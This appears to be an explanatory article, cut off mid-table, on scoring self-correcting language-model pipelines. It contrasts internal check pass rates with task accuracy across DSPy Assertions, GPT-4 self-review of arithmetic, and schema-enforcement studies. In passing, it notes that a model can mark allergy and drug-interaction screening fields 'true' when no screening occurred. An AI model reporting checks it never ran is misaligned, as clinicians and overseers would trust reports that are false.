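# Measuring self-correcting language-model pipelines: internal check pass rates and task accuracy

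## What a self-correcting pipeline is and the two ways to score it

A self-correcting pipeline is a program that has a large language model produce an output, checks that output, and has the model revise it or try again if the check fails. The output may be a database query, a computer program, an essay or a mathematical proof. Developers build these pipelines because models can sometimes fix mistakes in a first attempt when told what went wrong. They can score the results in two ways, by counting how many outputs pass the pipeline's own checks or by comparing the outputs with answers known to be correct. The two scores can differ widely, and a developer who has only the pass rate usually cannot tell by how much.

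### The loop, step by step

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that lets road-safety analysts in Wisconsin question a database of 4.4 million crash records in plain English. For example, an analyst might ask which five counties had the heaviest crash burden in a given year, weighted by severity. A language model first writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Ordinary code then checks that the query only reads data, refers to columns that exist and follows SQL grammar. The database runs the query, and a second call to a language model compares the question with the query and the first rows of the result.

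In the paper's example, the model's first query ranks counties by number of crashes. It runs without error and returns a believable list, but it fails the check because it leaves out the weighting, which gives a fatal crash five points and the mildest kind one. The pipeline puts the failed query and the criticism into the model's next prompt, and the model writes a new query that adds up the points, which passes. Each pass through checking and revising is called a round, and this answer needed a second round.

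Revising a failed output is the most common response, but a pipeline can also generate a new attempt or return to an earlier partial solution, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The loop stops when an output passes, but it normally also needs a retry limit because some outputs may never pass. Zhu and colleagues allow three rounds. The AI company Anthropic sells a loop of this kind as a service, and its *Define outcomes* gives a default limit of three and a maximum of 20.

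Developers decide what happens when a pipeline reaches its retry limit. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) introduced a programming tool that lets developers either halt the program with an error or log a warning and continue with an output that still fails. A short code sample in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) has no retry limit and returns an output only when the checking model has written "PASS", so every output it returns has passed, however good or bad the checking model is. A pass rate therefore means little unless readers know whether it counts attempts that ran out of retries.

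### Kinds of check

The simplest check is a rule that a few lines of code can test. For example, one rule in the paper by Singhvi and colleagues requires a search query to be shorter than 100 characters.

When the output is a program, the pipeline can run tests on it. A test for a sorting function might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a user asks for a "like" button, and the coding agent edits the program, runs the tests and returns a version that appears to work. Tests cover only the cases included by whoever wrote them, which may be the same model that wrote the program.

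Many qualities can't be checked by a rule or test, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the output and returns a verdict or a score. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, had one model write a cited one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. A second model, which could not see the first one's reasoning, opened every source and compared the brief with a written list of criteria. It rejected the first draft partly for taking a company's losses from a news article. It rejected the second because the new source was a press release filed with the regulator, and the criteria required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a judge with vague criteria tends to approve everything, since it can confirm that a topic appears in the brief without opening any sources.

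A formal proof checker is the strictest of the four. It reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If a student formalises the proof that two even numbers have an even sum but leaves a gap in it, the checker returns an error. Such a checker is close to a sound check, one that never accepts a wrong output. But it checks only the proof of the statement it is given, so a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

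Real pipelines often combine several kinds. The crash-record system uses rules in code, then execution, then an LLM judge.

### Two measures and four outcomes

The internal pass rate is the share of outputs that satisfy the pipeline's own checks. Task accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct by a standard the pipeline cannot access or influence. This standard, called the ground truth, may be reference answers, hidden tests, or expert judgments. Singhvi and colleagues reported both measures, calling them intrinsic and extrinsic quality.

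Zhu and colleagues built the ground truth for the crash records by having a model draft a reference query for each of 300 questions. Two analysts independently corrected each draft, and a third settled the cases where the corrected queries gave different results. An answer is correct if its rows match those of the reference query. Researchers sometimes let a check consult the ground truth during an experiment. Such an oracle check shows what the loop could achieve with perfect error detection, but it cannot be deployed because an analyst's new question has no reference query.

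Each output either passes or fails the check and is either correct or incorrect against the ground truth, so it falls into one of four cells. The counts below show how the crash-record system's original LLM judge rated 297 first-attempt queries, all of which had run without error.

| | Right by the ground truth | Wrong by the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes it** | 225 | 33 (false passes) |
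| **Check rejects it** | 17 (false alarms) | 22 |

The judge passed 258 of the 297 queries, or 87%, and 242 of the 297 were right, or 81%. These rates differ by less than six points, but the judge accepted 33 of the 55 wrong queries, or 60%. The rates are close because most queries were right, and because rejecting right queries lowers the pass rate while accepting wrong ones raises it. A check that made equal numbers of both mistakes would have a pass rate equal to the accuracy, and could still be useless for finding errors.

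A false pass ends the loop with a wrong answer, so the model can't repair it. A false alarm sends a right answer back for revision. Nowicki and Bhat say an over-strict judge adds one extra loop, but that is a little optimistic, since the model may also break the answer while revising it. In the Anthropic code sample from 2024, the judge calls a program "generally correct" but rejects it over error handling and missing documentation. Both were among the judge's criteria, so the rejection was justified by those criteria, but it was a false alarm for someone who cares only whether the program works.

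Checkers that accept fewer wrong answers tend to reject more correct ones. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this in a cascade, where a small model answers, a second model checks, and rejected questions go to a stronger model instead of back to the first. On hard mathematics problems, a cheap checker accepted 42% of the small model's wrong answers, while two stronger checkers accepted between 5% and 9%. But one of the stronger checkers rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

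The correction rate is the share of initially wrong outputs that revision makes right, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right outputs that revision makes wrong. These two rates and the starting accuracy determine the final accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues ran their loop with the original judge on all 300 questions, revision corrected two answers and corrupted two, so accuracy stayed at 80.7%. A later version gave the judge the agency's definitions of each database field and gave the model evidence from the failed result. With these changes, revision corrected ten answers and corrupted one, raising accuracy to 83.7%. The researchers designed that version after studying failures on the same 300 questions, so the gain on new questions could well be smaller.

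### A worked example

For example, a pipeline might answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Its check passes 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so the internal pass rate is 70%. The other 30 answers, 6 right and 24 wrong, go back to the model, which revises them until they all pass. The revisions fix 6 of the 24 wrong answers and break 3 of the 6 right ones.

| | Before revision | After revision |
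|---|---|---|
| Right and passed | 54 | 63 |
| Wrong and passed (false passes) | 16 | 37 |
| Right and rejected (false alarms) | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong and rejected | 24 | 0 |
| **Internal pass rate** | **70%** | **100%** |
| **Task accuracy** | **60%** | **63%** |

The model ends with 63 correct answers: 54 that passed the check the first time, 6 that it fixed, and 3 that the check wrongly flagged but that were still correct after revision. The pass rate has risen by 30 percentage points and accuracy by 3.

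Most of the rise comes from the 18 wrong answers that passed after the model revised them but were still wrong. The number of false passes has more than doubled. Since the loop repeats until the check accepts an answer, a wrong answer gets several chances to pass.

A pass is also weaker evidence that an answer is right than it was before revision. In the first round, 54 of the 70 passing answers (77%) were right; after revision, 63% of passing answers were. A user who had discarded the 30 rejected answers instead would have had fewer answers but more reason to trust each one. Even perfect revision could not have raised accuracy above 84%, because the 16 wrong answers that passed in the first round were never sent back to the model.

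### Why developers report the pass rate

Measuring the pass rate takes little extra work, because a pipeline already has to run its check on every output to decide whether to stop. Many systems also store the verdicts. The service that Anthropic documents emits a record after each evaluation, with the result, an explanation and the round number, so counting the satisfied results takes a line or two of code. Task accuracy requires labels, and for the crash database, two analysts had to read every reference query to produce them.

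The internal check pass rate is also a good measure of some things that matter a great deal when a pipeline's output feeds another program, such as whether the output has the right format. Programs commonly exchange data in a text format called JSON, and a schema lists the fields that a JSON message must contain and the type of each. If an output matches its schema, the next program can read it without crashing. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* offers developers this guarantee.

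In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) had three small open models fill in structured records for 320 invented clinical cases, producing 960 records, and used a program to check the format of each. Up to three repair attempts per record raised the pass rate from 89.0% to 99.0%. Most failures were trivial to a human reader, such as "BD" for a drug taken twice a day where the schema required "BID", but a single one can make a billing system reject a claim. The third repair attempt never fixed a record, so paying for it did not improve the pass rate.

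Shen did not assess whether the diagnoses and prescriptions were right, and says that a valid format does not imply clinical correctness. A well-formed code for a diagnosis that does not exist would pass, as would a false statement in the right field. The schema requires the entries for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening to be "true", but a model can write "true" even if no screening took place.

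Models that always produce valid output can differ widely in how often that output is correct. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four models 300 synthetic restaurant orders and constrained their output to a schema. All four produced valid orders every time, but the best model got the whole order exactly right in 81.3% of cases and the weakest in 2.0%. This standard is strict enough that a missing default size counted as a failure, but some failures were more serious. The weakest model accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap in data extraction, where models that matched the schema more than 97% of the time still got between 17% and 31% of the individual values wrong.

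A pipeline's pass rate can be a poor estimate of its accuracy. Rajput and colleagues measured both in a cascade that answered school mathematics problems and retrained its small model after each batch on corrections to the rejected answers. The checking model judged about 3% of the delivered answers wrong, and that share hardly changed between batches even though the retraining was making the small model worse. According to the answer key, 14% to 32% of the delivered answers were wrong, depending on the batch. This was a single training run with small models, so the exact results could differ in another run, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

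## DSPy Assertions: four pipelines scored on both measures

Few studies record both the internal pass rate and task accuracy for the same pipeline. Singhvi and colleagues did so in 2023 for four pipelines built with DSPy, an open-source framework for composing programs from several language-model calls. Their checks raised most of the pass rates, some by a great deal, while the share of correct answers rose slightly in one pipeline, barely changed in another and fell in a third. The paper reports a much larger improvement in the fourth pipeline's score, but that score consists almost entirely of the checks themselves.

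### How a failed check triggers a retry

A developer writes a condition, such as "the search query has fewer than 100 characters", and an error message. The condition goes into one of two commands, Assert or Suggest, which differ only in what happens when the retries run out.

The pipeline counts retries up to a set limit. If the condition holds, the program moves on and the count resets to zero. If the condition fails before the count reaches the limit, the count goes up by one and DSPy calls the model again, adding the failed output and the developer's error message to the prompt. If the condition fails once the count has reached the limit, Assert stops the program with an error, whereas Suggest logs a warning and lets the failed output through. The experiments used Suggest, so an output that still failed after the last retry stayed in the results and counted as a failure.

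In an example from the old documentation for DSPy Assertions, which allowed two retries by default, a user asks who acted in the short film *The Shore* and is also the youngest actress to have played Ophelia for the Royal Shakespeare Company. The model's search query spells out both descriptions and exceeds the 100-character limit. On the retry, the model shortens it to "actress Ophelia RSC Hamlet" plus "actress The Shore", which passes. But the pipeline had already retrieved a passage naming Kerry Condon as the youngest Ophelia, so the new query still looks for a name the pipeline has found, when the useful search would have been for Kerry Condon and *The Shore*.

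### The experiment

Singhvi and colleagues define intrinsic quality as how well outputs conform to the program's assertions, so it is an internal pass rate. Extrinsic quality is the effect on the task itself, often on properties that developers "cannot assert directly without access to ground-truth labels", so it should be task accuracy.

All four pipelines used questions from HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. MultiHopQA writes two search queries and then answers the question. LongFormQA writes a paragraph with citations. QuizGen receives a question with its correct answer and writes multiple-choice options. TweetGen answers the question in a tweet. The model was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and the test set had 500 questions that the dataset labels as hard.

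The baseline, called Vanilla, ran each program without checks. The "Infer w/ Assert" version added checks and retries while the program ran. For quizzes and tweets, the prompts in both versions included the rules that the checks tested.

| Pipeline | Measure (%) | Paper's category | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopQA | Suggestions passed | Intrinsic | 66.2 | 88.0 |
| | Retrieval recall | Extrinsic | 36.6 | 39.0 |
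| | Answer correct | Extrinsic | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| LongFormQA | Citations faithful | Intrinsic | 78.8 | 90.8 |
| | Citation recall | Extrinsic | 52.1 | 57.8 |
| | Citation precision | Extrinsic | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| | Answer present | Extrinsic | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| QuizGen | Valid JSON | Intrinsic | 37.6 | 98.8 |
| | Answer among the options | Intrinsic | 34.8 | 76.6 |
| | Validity | Extrinsic | 30.5 | 70.5 |
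| TweetGen | No hashtags | Intrinsic | 19.8 | 67.6 |
| | Answer present | Intrinsic | 46.0 | 41.0 |
| | Within 280 characters | Intrinsic | 99.6 | 96.6 |
| | Engaging | Intrinsic | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| | Faithful to sources | Intrinsic | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| | Quality | Extrinsic | 30.5 | 30.6 |

### Answers and citations

In MultiHopQA, the pass rate rose by almost 22 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 1.4 points, from 208 correct answers to 215. This second increase is small enough that it may be chance. In describing this pipeline, the paper gives the low end of the accuracy gains as 3.4%, which is the 1.4-point increase divided by the original share of 41.6%.

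One would expect these checks to have a small effect. They require each query to be short and different from earlier queries, on the theory that such queries find better passages and that better passages lead to better answers. Neither step is reliable. Most of the problems with the searches were unrelated to query length, and retrieval recall, the share of the evidence listed in the dataset that the searches found, rose by only 2.4 points and was still below 40%.

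LongFormQA's checks are closer to what the researchers wanted. One requires a citation every sentence or two, and another asks the language model whether each cited passage supports the text before it. HotPotQA lists the articles that support each answer, so the researchers could score citations independently of the pipeline. Recall, the share of the listed articles that the paragraph cited, rose by 5.7 points. Precision, the share of citations that pointed to a listed article, rose by 5.4 points. The checks covered sourcing rather than the answer itself, and the right answer appeared in only one more paragraph out of 500.

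### Scores that contain the checks

QuizGen's validity score more than doubled, but the appendix defines validity entirely in terms of the three things that the pipeline checks: valid JSON, the correct answer among the options, and wrong options that a language model considers plausible. A quiz scores zero unless it meets the first two conditions, and otherwise its score is the average of all three.

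This definition allows a short calculation. Let A be the share of quizzes that meet the first two conditions, and p the share of those whose wrong options the judge accepts. Then

validity = A × (2 + p) / 3

so validity always lies between two-thirds of A and A. If every quiz that contained the answer was also valid JSON, as the figures suggest, A rose from 34.8% to 76.6%. Validity would then have reached at least 51% even if the judge had rejected every set of wrong options. The "extrinsic" score is the pass rate with different weights.

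The model also has no question to answer, because the program gives it the correct answer and asks it to write a set of options that includes that answer. This is a reasonable tool for a teacher who already has an answer key, and a developer could run the same check in real use. But no one outside the pipeline judged the quality of the quizzes. The retries may also have had a side effect. On the same assumption, the number of quizzes that were valid JSON but left out the correct answer rose from 14 to 111 out of 500, as retries fixed the format of quizzes that had other faults.

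TweetGen's quality score is built in a similar way. A tweet scores zero unless it contains the correct answer and fits within 280 characters, and otherwise it gets the average of all five checks. The score hardly moved, from 30.5% to 30.6%, because a drop in accuracy offset a gain on the other checks. The number of tweets containing the correct answer fell from 230 to 205, while the average score of those tweets rose from about 66% to 75%, almost entirely because fewer of them had hashtags.

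The loss is even more striking because this pipeline had an oracle check. At run time, it compared each tweet with the reference answer and prompted the model to revise if the answer was missing. The error message did not include the answer, so the model still had to find it, but the check should still have raised accuracy.

The faithfulness check uses a language model to judge whether the tweet is grounded in the retrieved passages, but in the program printed in the appendix, the model receives the text "N/A" in place of those passages. If the researchers ran the code as printed, the model could judge only whether the tweet sounded plausible. The measured share of faithful tweets fell by almost nine points.

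### Checks that conflict

Singhvi and colleagues attribute the flat quality score to "conflicting suggestions". The program checks, in order, that a tweet has no hashtags, fits the length limit, contains the correct answer, is engaging and is faithful. A revision that satisfies one rule can break another. Their example is a question about the treaty that left Hungary landlocked. One version of the pipeline produced a plain tweet naming the Treaty of Trianon, which had no hashtag but failed the engagement check. Another version produced a tweet with the phrase "gripping tale", which passed the engagement check but broke the hashtag rule by ending with "#HistoryUnveiled".

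Conflict between checks could also explain the lost answers. The answer check sends back only tweets that lack the answer, so apart from random variation between runs, the losses must come from revisions triggered by other checks, for example to make a correct tweet livelier. Corruption outweighed correction. The researchers also ran the pipeline on 300 development questions, and repeated both runs with a prompt that didn't mention the rules. The share of tweets with the right answer fell in all four comparisons, by 3.4 to 6.4 points, so the decline is probably real.

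As the paper presents them, two of the four headline results are evidence about accuracy. MultiHopQA shows a small and uncertain gain in correct answers, and LongFormQA shows better citations with no change in answers. QuizGen provides no evidence about accuracy. TweetGen provides evidence of harm, but only in a column that the paper lists as intrinsic.

### Worked examples in place of retries

DSPy can also "compile" a program, which means that an optimiser runs it on training questions, keeps the runs that score well and puts them into the prompt as worked examples. Singhvi and colleagues tested compiled programs without checks, with checks during compilation only, and with checks both during compilation and while the finished program ran. When checks are active during compilation, the examples must pass them, and some show a failed attempt followed by its repair.

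The results for MultiHopQA separate the two measures more clearly than the comparison without examples.

| MultiHopQA version | Suggestions passed | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no checks | 66.2% | 41.6% |
| No examples, checks while running | 88.0% | 43.0% |
| Examples, no checks | 63.4% | 40.4% |
| Examples made with checks | 71.6% | 46.2% |
| Examples made with checks, checks while running | 91.6% | 45.4% |

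The most accurate version passes its checks less often than either version that retries. Adding retries to it raised the pass rate by 20 points and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference of four questions that could easily be noise. A developer who chose a version by pass rate would pay for extra model calls without gaining accuracy.

In LongFormQA, the version with the most faithful citations (91.8%) had the smallest share of paragraphs containing the right answer (55.4%, against 60.2% for the plain baseline). However, the same version scored best on answers in the development questions, which weakens the evidence of harm.

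Examples also fixed bad formatting better than retries did. QuizGen compiled without checks always produced valid JSON and reached a validity of 81.7%, compared with 70.5% for retries alone. Compiling had an inconsistent effect on tweets. Under the full prompt, compiling with checks rather than without them raised the share of tweets counted as engaging from 2% to 73%. Under the minimal prompt, it lowered the share from 46.6% to 2.6%. Singhvi and colleagues found that the unengaging tweets were short, and suspected that the cause was an imprecise error message or another conflict between rules.

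### What replaced assertions

These results come from one model that is now several generations old, and DSPy's maintainers have since withdrawn support for assertions. DSPy's *Output Refinement* lists two replacements as of version 2.6, BestOfN and Refine. BestOfN runs the same step up to N times and returns the first output whose score reaches a threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does. Refine does the same, but after a failed attempt, a language model reads the output and the scoring function's code and writes hints for the next attempt.

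The change removes the developer's error message and replaces a yes-or-no condition with a score, but it doesn't make the check a better guide to accuracy. One example in the documentation requests summaries of about 75 words and allows 50 attempts. Its scoring formula subtracts 1/125 for every word above or below 75, and the threshold is 0.9, so any text of 63 to 87 words passes, regardless of content. Another example, meant to ensure factual correctness, asks a language model whether a statement is true but provides no source to consult, so the judge is in much the same position as the one that received "N/A" in 2023.

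### Schema checks on newer models

Valid JSON has become much easier to get. *The Structured Output Benchmark* also builds its text records from HotPotQA, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the schema on 99.9% of them but got every value right on only 49%. Part of that gap comes from strict scoring, since "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American". In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), 10 of 23 apparent content errors disappeared when the researchers ignored differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.

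The benchmark's accuracy score also includes a check, because a record that breaks the schema gets zero even if its values are right. This affects an experiment on 115 meeting transcripts in which the researchers had the model's provider enforce the schema. With enforcement, the share of valid records from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Dividing accuracy by the share of valid records gives about 28% in both cases, so the model extracted values about as well with enforcement as without it. The other two models show the same pattern. A company whose software can't read invalid records would still benefit from enforcement, but only because more records would be valid.

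Retrying remains common, partly because some rules are too complicated to enforce while the model is writing. Verma (2026, *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*) tested a loop much like the one from 2023 on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using questions from HotPotQA and a dataset about company finances. Code checked each output against a schema, and if the output failed, the model got up to three more attempts with the error message added to the prompt. Of 973 runs, 948 ended with valid output at every step, but Verma did not measure whether the answers were right.

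A high final pass rate should be read with caution, because a loop that stops at the first pass can't lower its own pass rate. In the clinical pipeline that Shen tested, 96 records went from failing to passing and none went from passing to failing. Shen reports very small p-values for the improvement, but no passing record could have failed later, since the loop never sends one back to the model. Accuracy can still fall if a check rejects a right answer and the model replaces it with a wrong one.

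Changing the rules can also change the pass rate, even when the outputs stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 checks in Verma's study, mostly because its text was slightly too long. When Verma rechecked the same 178 outputs against a schema with higher length limits, only 10 failed. Some failures were effectively false alarms. For example, one model had to turn a street address into an identifier and wrote "888_7th_avenue", which matched the address but broke a rule that identifiers start with a letter.

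### What the error message tells the model

Verma found that the checker's error messages often hid the real problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped its JSON in the marks used to format code blocks, and the checker rejected the output as unreadable without checking it against the other rules. More than half of these wrapped outputs also broke another rule, usually a length limit. The checker reported this only after the model had removed the marks, by which time it had used one or two retries. All 24 steps that ran out of retries ended with text that was too long. Verma suggests removing the marks before checking, so that the first message reports the real problem, but did not test this.

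*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested better error messages in text-based games, where winning is measured separately from the check. When the message for an invalid move listed the valid alternatives, a Qwen model won 36 of 50 games instead of 14, and a Llama model won 29 instead of 8, with the same limit of four calls. Doubling the limit while keeping the raw error messages won no additional games on a subset of 15. Messages giving only the error's location and the offending value were hardly better than the raw ones.

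This is a much larger gain in task success than any check produced in MultiHopQA or TweetGen, which makes sense because a list of valid moves gives the model information it needs to win. The message "The tweet does not include the correct answer" signals that something is missing, and "query should be short" may be unrelated to why the answer is wrong. However, developers can list the valid options only when there are few of them, which is seldom true of answers to open questions.

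### When enforcing a format changes the answer

Constrained decoding removes the need for format retries. At each step, software blocks every word or word fragment that would break the schema, so the output always passes the format check. The pass rate is therefore uninformative, and only the effect on answer accuracy remains to be measured.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports a case in which enforcing a schema made small models less accurate. The schema had room only for the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The practical loss was smaller, because many of the right answers without enforcement came in a form that a program couldn't read. About 12% of outputs were both valid and right without enforcement, against 11% with it. But the share that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%,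 and a program can't catch those errors by checking the format.

One likely cause is that the schema leaves the model no room to work through the problem. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. A light requirement for valid JSON lowered accuracy by nine points, which could be chance. Detailed formatting instructions lowered it by 26 points. When the researchers forced the model to reply through a function call, it skipped its visible reasoning and accuracy dropped to 10%.

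Researchers disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers scores more. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking had the larger effect on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three open-weight models. Asking for JSON barely lowered scores, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies included Qwen3-8B. Asking it for JSON lowered its score by about nine points on the competition mathematics in Lee and colleagues' study, but only slightly on the school-level problems in the other, so the difficulty of the questions may explain some of the disagreement.

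*Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that using software to enforce an output format consistently improves results. It compares output with and without enforcement, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Enforcement can help by ruling out impossible answers as well as malformed ones. Results could still be worse than with free text, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to ask for JSON at all.

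The problem may be getting smaller for commercial models. Three of the four that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but nothing enforced it. For the others, letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of the loss. Because the results vary so much, developers have to measure a schema's effect on accuracy for their own model and task.

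### Valid output from damaged evidence

A pass rate can even rise when a pipeline's input gets worse. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) took 60 cases based on a public database of complaints about US financial companies and prepared four versions of the evidence for each. One was complete, one was condensed with details lost, one had parts missing, and one had conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 decided each case, audited the decision and then handled any escalation, with one call per stage and no retries. The table gives the share of outputs in the required format.

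| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Condensed | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% |

All nine figures are higher for damaged evidence than for complete evidence, although the three increases for missing parts are small enough to be due to chance. In the same comparisons, what Rahman calls stage success fell from 42–52% to zero.

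That fall is in the success rate, which does not measure accuracy. An output counted as a success if it had the right format and the model had given a positive verdict in a field called "validity_judgment". Every well-formatted output had a positive verdict when the evidence was complete, and none did when it was damaged. Refusing a positive verdict on damaged evidence may well be the right response, and the model's audits flagged the damage in all 141 cases where their format was valid. No one compared the decisions with reference answers, and Rahman notes that the success measure comes from the model's own output, not from independent judges.

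The rise in valid output is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its evidence. Rahman suggests that shorter evidence may have left the model with less to fit into the required format, but did not test this. The study covers one model in a single run. About half the outputs were invalid even with complete evidence, so the rate had room to rise in a way it could not in a pipeline that almost always produces valid output. In Rahman's pipeline, though, someone who monitored only the share of valid outputs would have seen it rise as the evidence got worse.

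## GPT-4 reviewing its own arithmetic: answers fixed and answers broken

Most of the checks in the DSPy pipelines were rules about form. A developer can instead ask the model to reread its own answer and look for mistakes, which requires no rules, tests or second model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois tried this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 200 school arithmetic problems. GPT-4 got 191 right at the first attempt and 183 right after one round of reviewing its answers.

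### The review prompts

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) sent the model three prompts for each problem. They first asked for a solution. The second prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then asked the model to improve its answer based on those problems. The model could keep its answer, and it received no information about whether the answer was right. They call this intrinsic self-correction.

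The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, each with a single number as its answer. In one, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first reduced the number of guests to 12, then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave $18. On review, it removed the double reduction and gave the right answer, $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days and pays $5 for every four. The model first gave the right answer, $75, but when asked to find errors, it reported a mistake in its calculation and changed to a wrong answer.

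The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems and the other models answered 200 each.

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some of the damage could come from a prompt that presupposes problems, but none of the prompts Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy. They gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 a more neutral prompt, which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect. They also tried "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With that wording, GPT-4-Turbo got only one fewer problem right out of 200, but Llama 2's accuracy still fell to 41.5% after two rounds.

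The paper doesn't report an internal pass rate, but an answer that the model leaves unchanged has in effect passed its review. By that standard, GPT-3.5 passed 74.7% of its answers over two rounds, close to the 75.9% that were right before the review. But the model was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

### Using the answer key to decide when to stop

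Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. A method called RCI raised scores by about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the self-correction loops in those papers relied on an oracle check, because they compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped once the two matched. With the same stopping rule, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 195, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

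They object that anyone who has the reference answers has little reason to ask a model for them. The rule also distorts the measurement, because a loop that never revises a right answer can't break one. Knowing which answers to leave alone is the hard part of self-correction, and here the answer key supplies that knowledge. The difference is largest on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key but fell to 38.1% after one round of review without it. On multiple-choice questions, each rejection also rules out an option, so even a model that guessed at random would improve.

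An oracle check, which uses the answer key, can still be useful in an experiment that discloses it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) told models when an answer was wrong but not where, to measure fixing errors separately from finding them. It also took a majority vote over ten independent answers, which needs no key. On the MathQA problem set, the small model LLaMA 3B started at 36% accuracy and reached 59% with one revision method and 81% with another. The vote reached 71%, so one of the revision methods scored lower than the vote even though the model was told which answers were wrong.

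Several papers had reported that copies of a model could improve their answers by debating. Huang and colleagues also compared debate with majority voting at the same number of responses. With nine responses per problem on GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0%, while a majority vote reached 88.2%. The debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but used nine times as many responses.

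Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful. One task in *Self-Refine* (2023), a paper on revising with a model's own feedback, was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. With those prompts, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

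### Corrections minus corruptions

A single accuracy figure does not show how many answers a review fixes and how many it breaks. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) separates the two algebraically. Let p0 be accuracy before the review, p1 accuracy after it, c the correction rate and γ the corruption rate.

The answers that are right at the end are the right ones that survived and the wrong ones that the review fixed:

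p1 = p0(1 − γ) + (1 − p0)c

Subtracting p0 from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

This holds exactly for any set of answers scored before and after, because it only counts them. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger than the second, which is the same as

c > γ × p0 / (1 − p0)

The fraction p0 / (1 − p0) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 75% accuracy it is 3, so the correction rate must be more than three times the corruption rate for the review to raise accuracy. At 95% it is 19, so a review that breaks more than one in 19 right answers (about 5.3%) will lower accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

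GPT-4 started with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, so its multiplier was about 21. It had eight fewer right answers after the review, so it broke eight more than it fixed. It could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong answers, and so broken anywhere from eight to 17 of the right ones. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Without the separate counts, it is also harder to judge whether the loss was due to chance, which is a much more plausible explanation for 17 breaks and nine fixes than for eight breaks and no fixes.

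Reitich shows that the oracle run is more informative. It never revised a right answer, so to gain four it must have corrected four of the nine wrong answers. The ordinary review used the same model and prompts, so it probably fixed about four or fewer, which would mean it broke between eight and 12. This is only a guess, because the researchers ran GPT-4 with a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run.

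### What happens when one model sees another's work

Reitich also measured both rates directly. In one experiment, a small model solved 500 generated arithmetic problems on its own, then solved them again after seeing another model's worked solutions, with no instruction to criticise them.

| Model answering | Solution from | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
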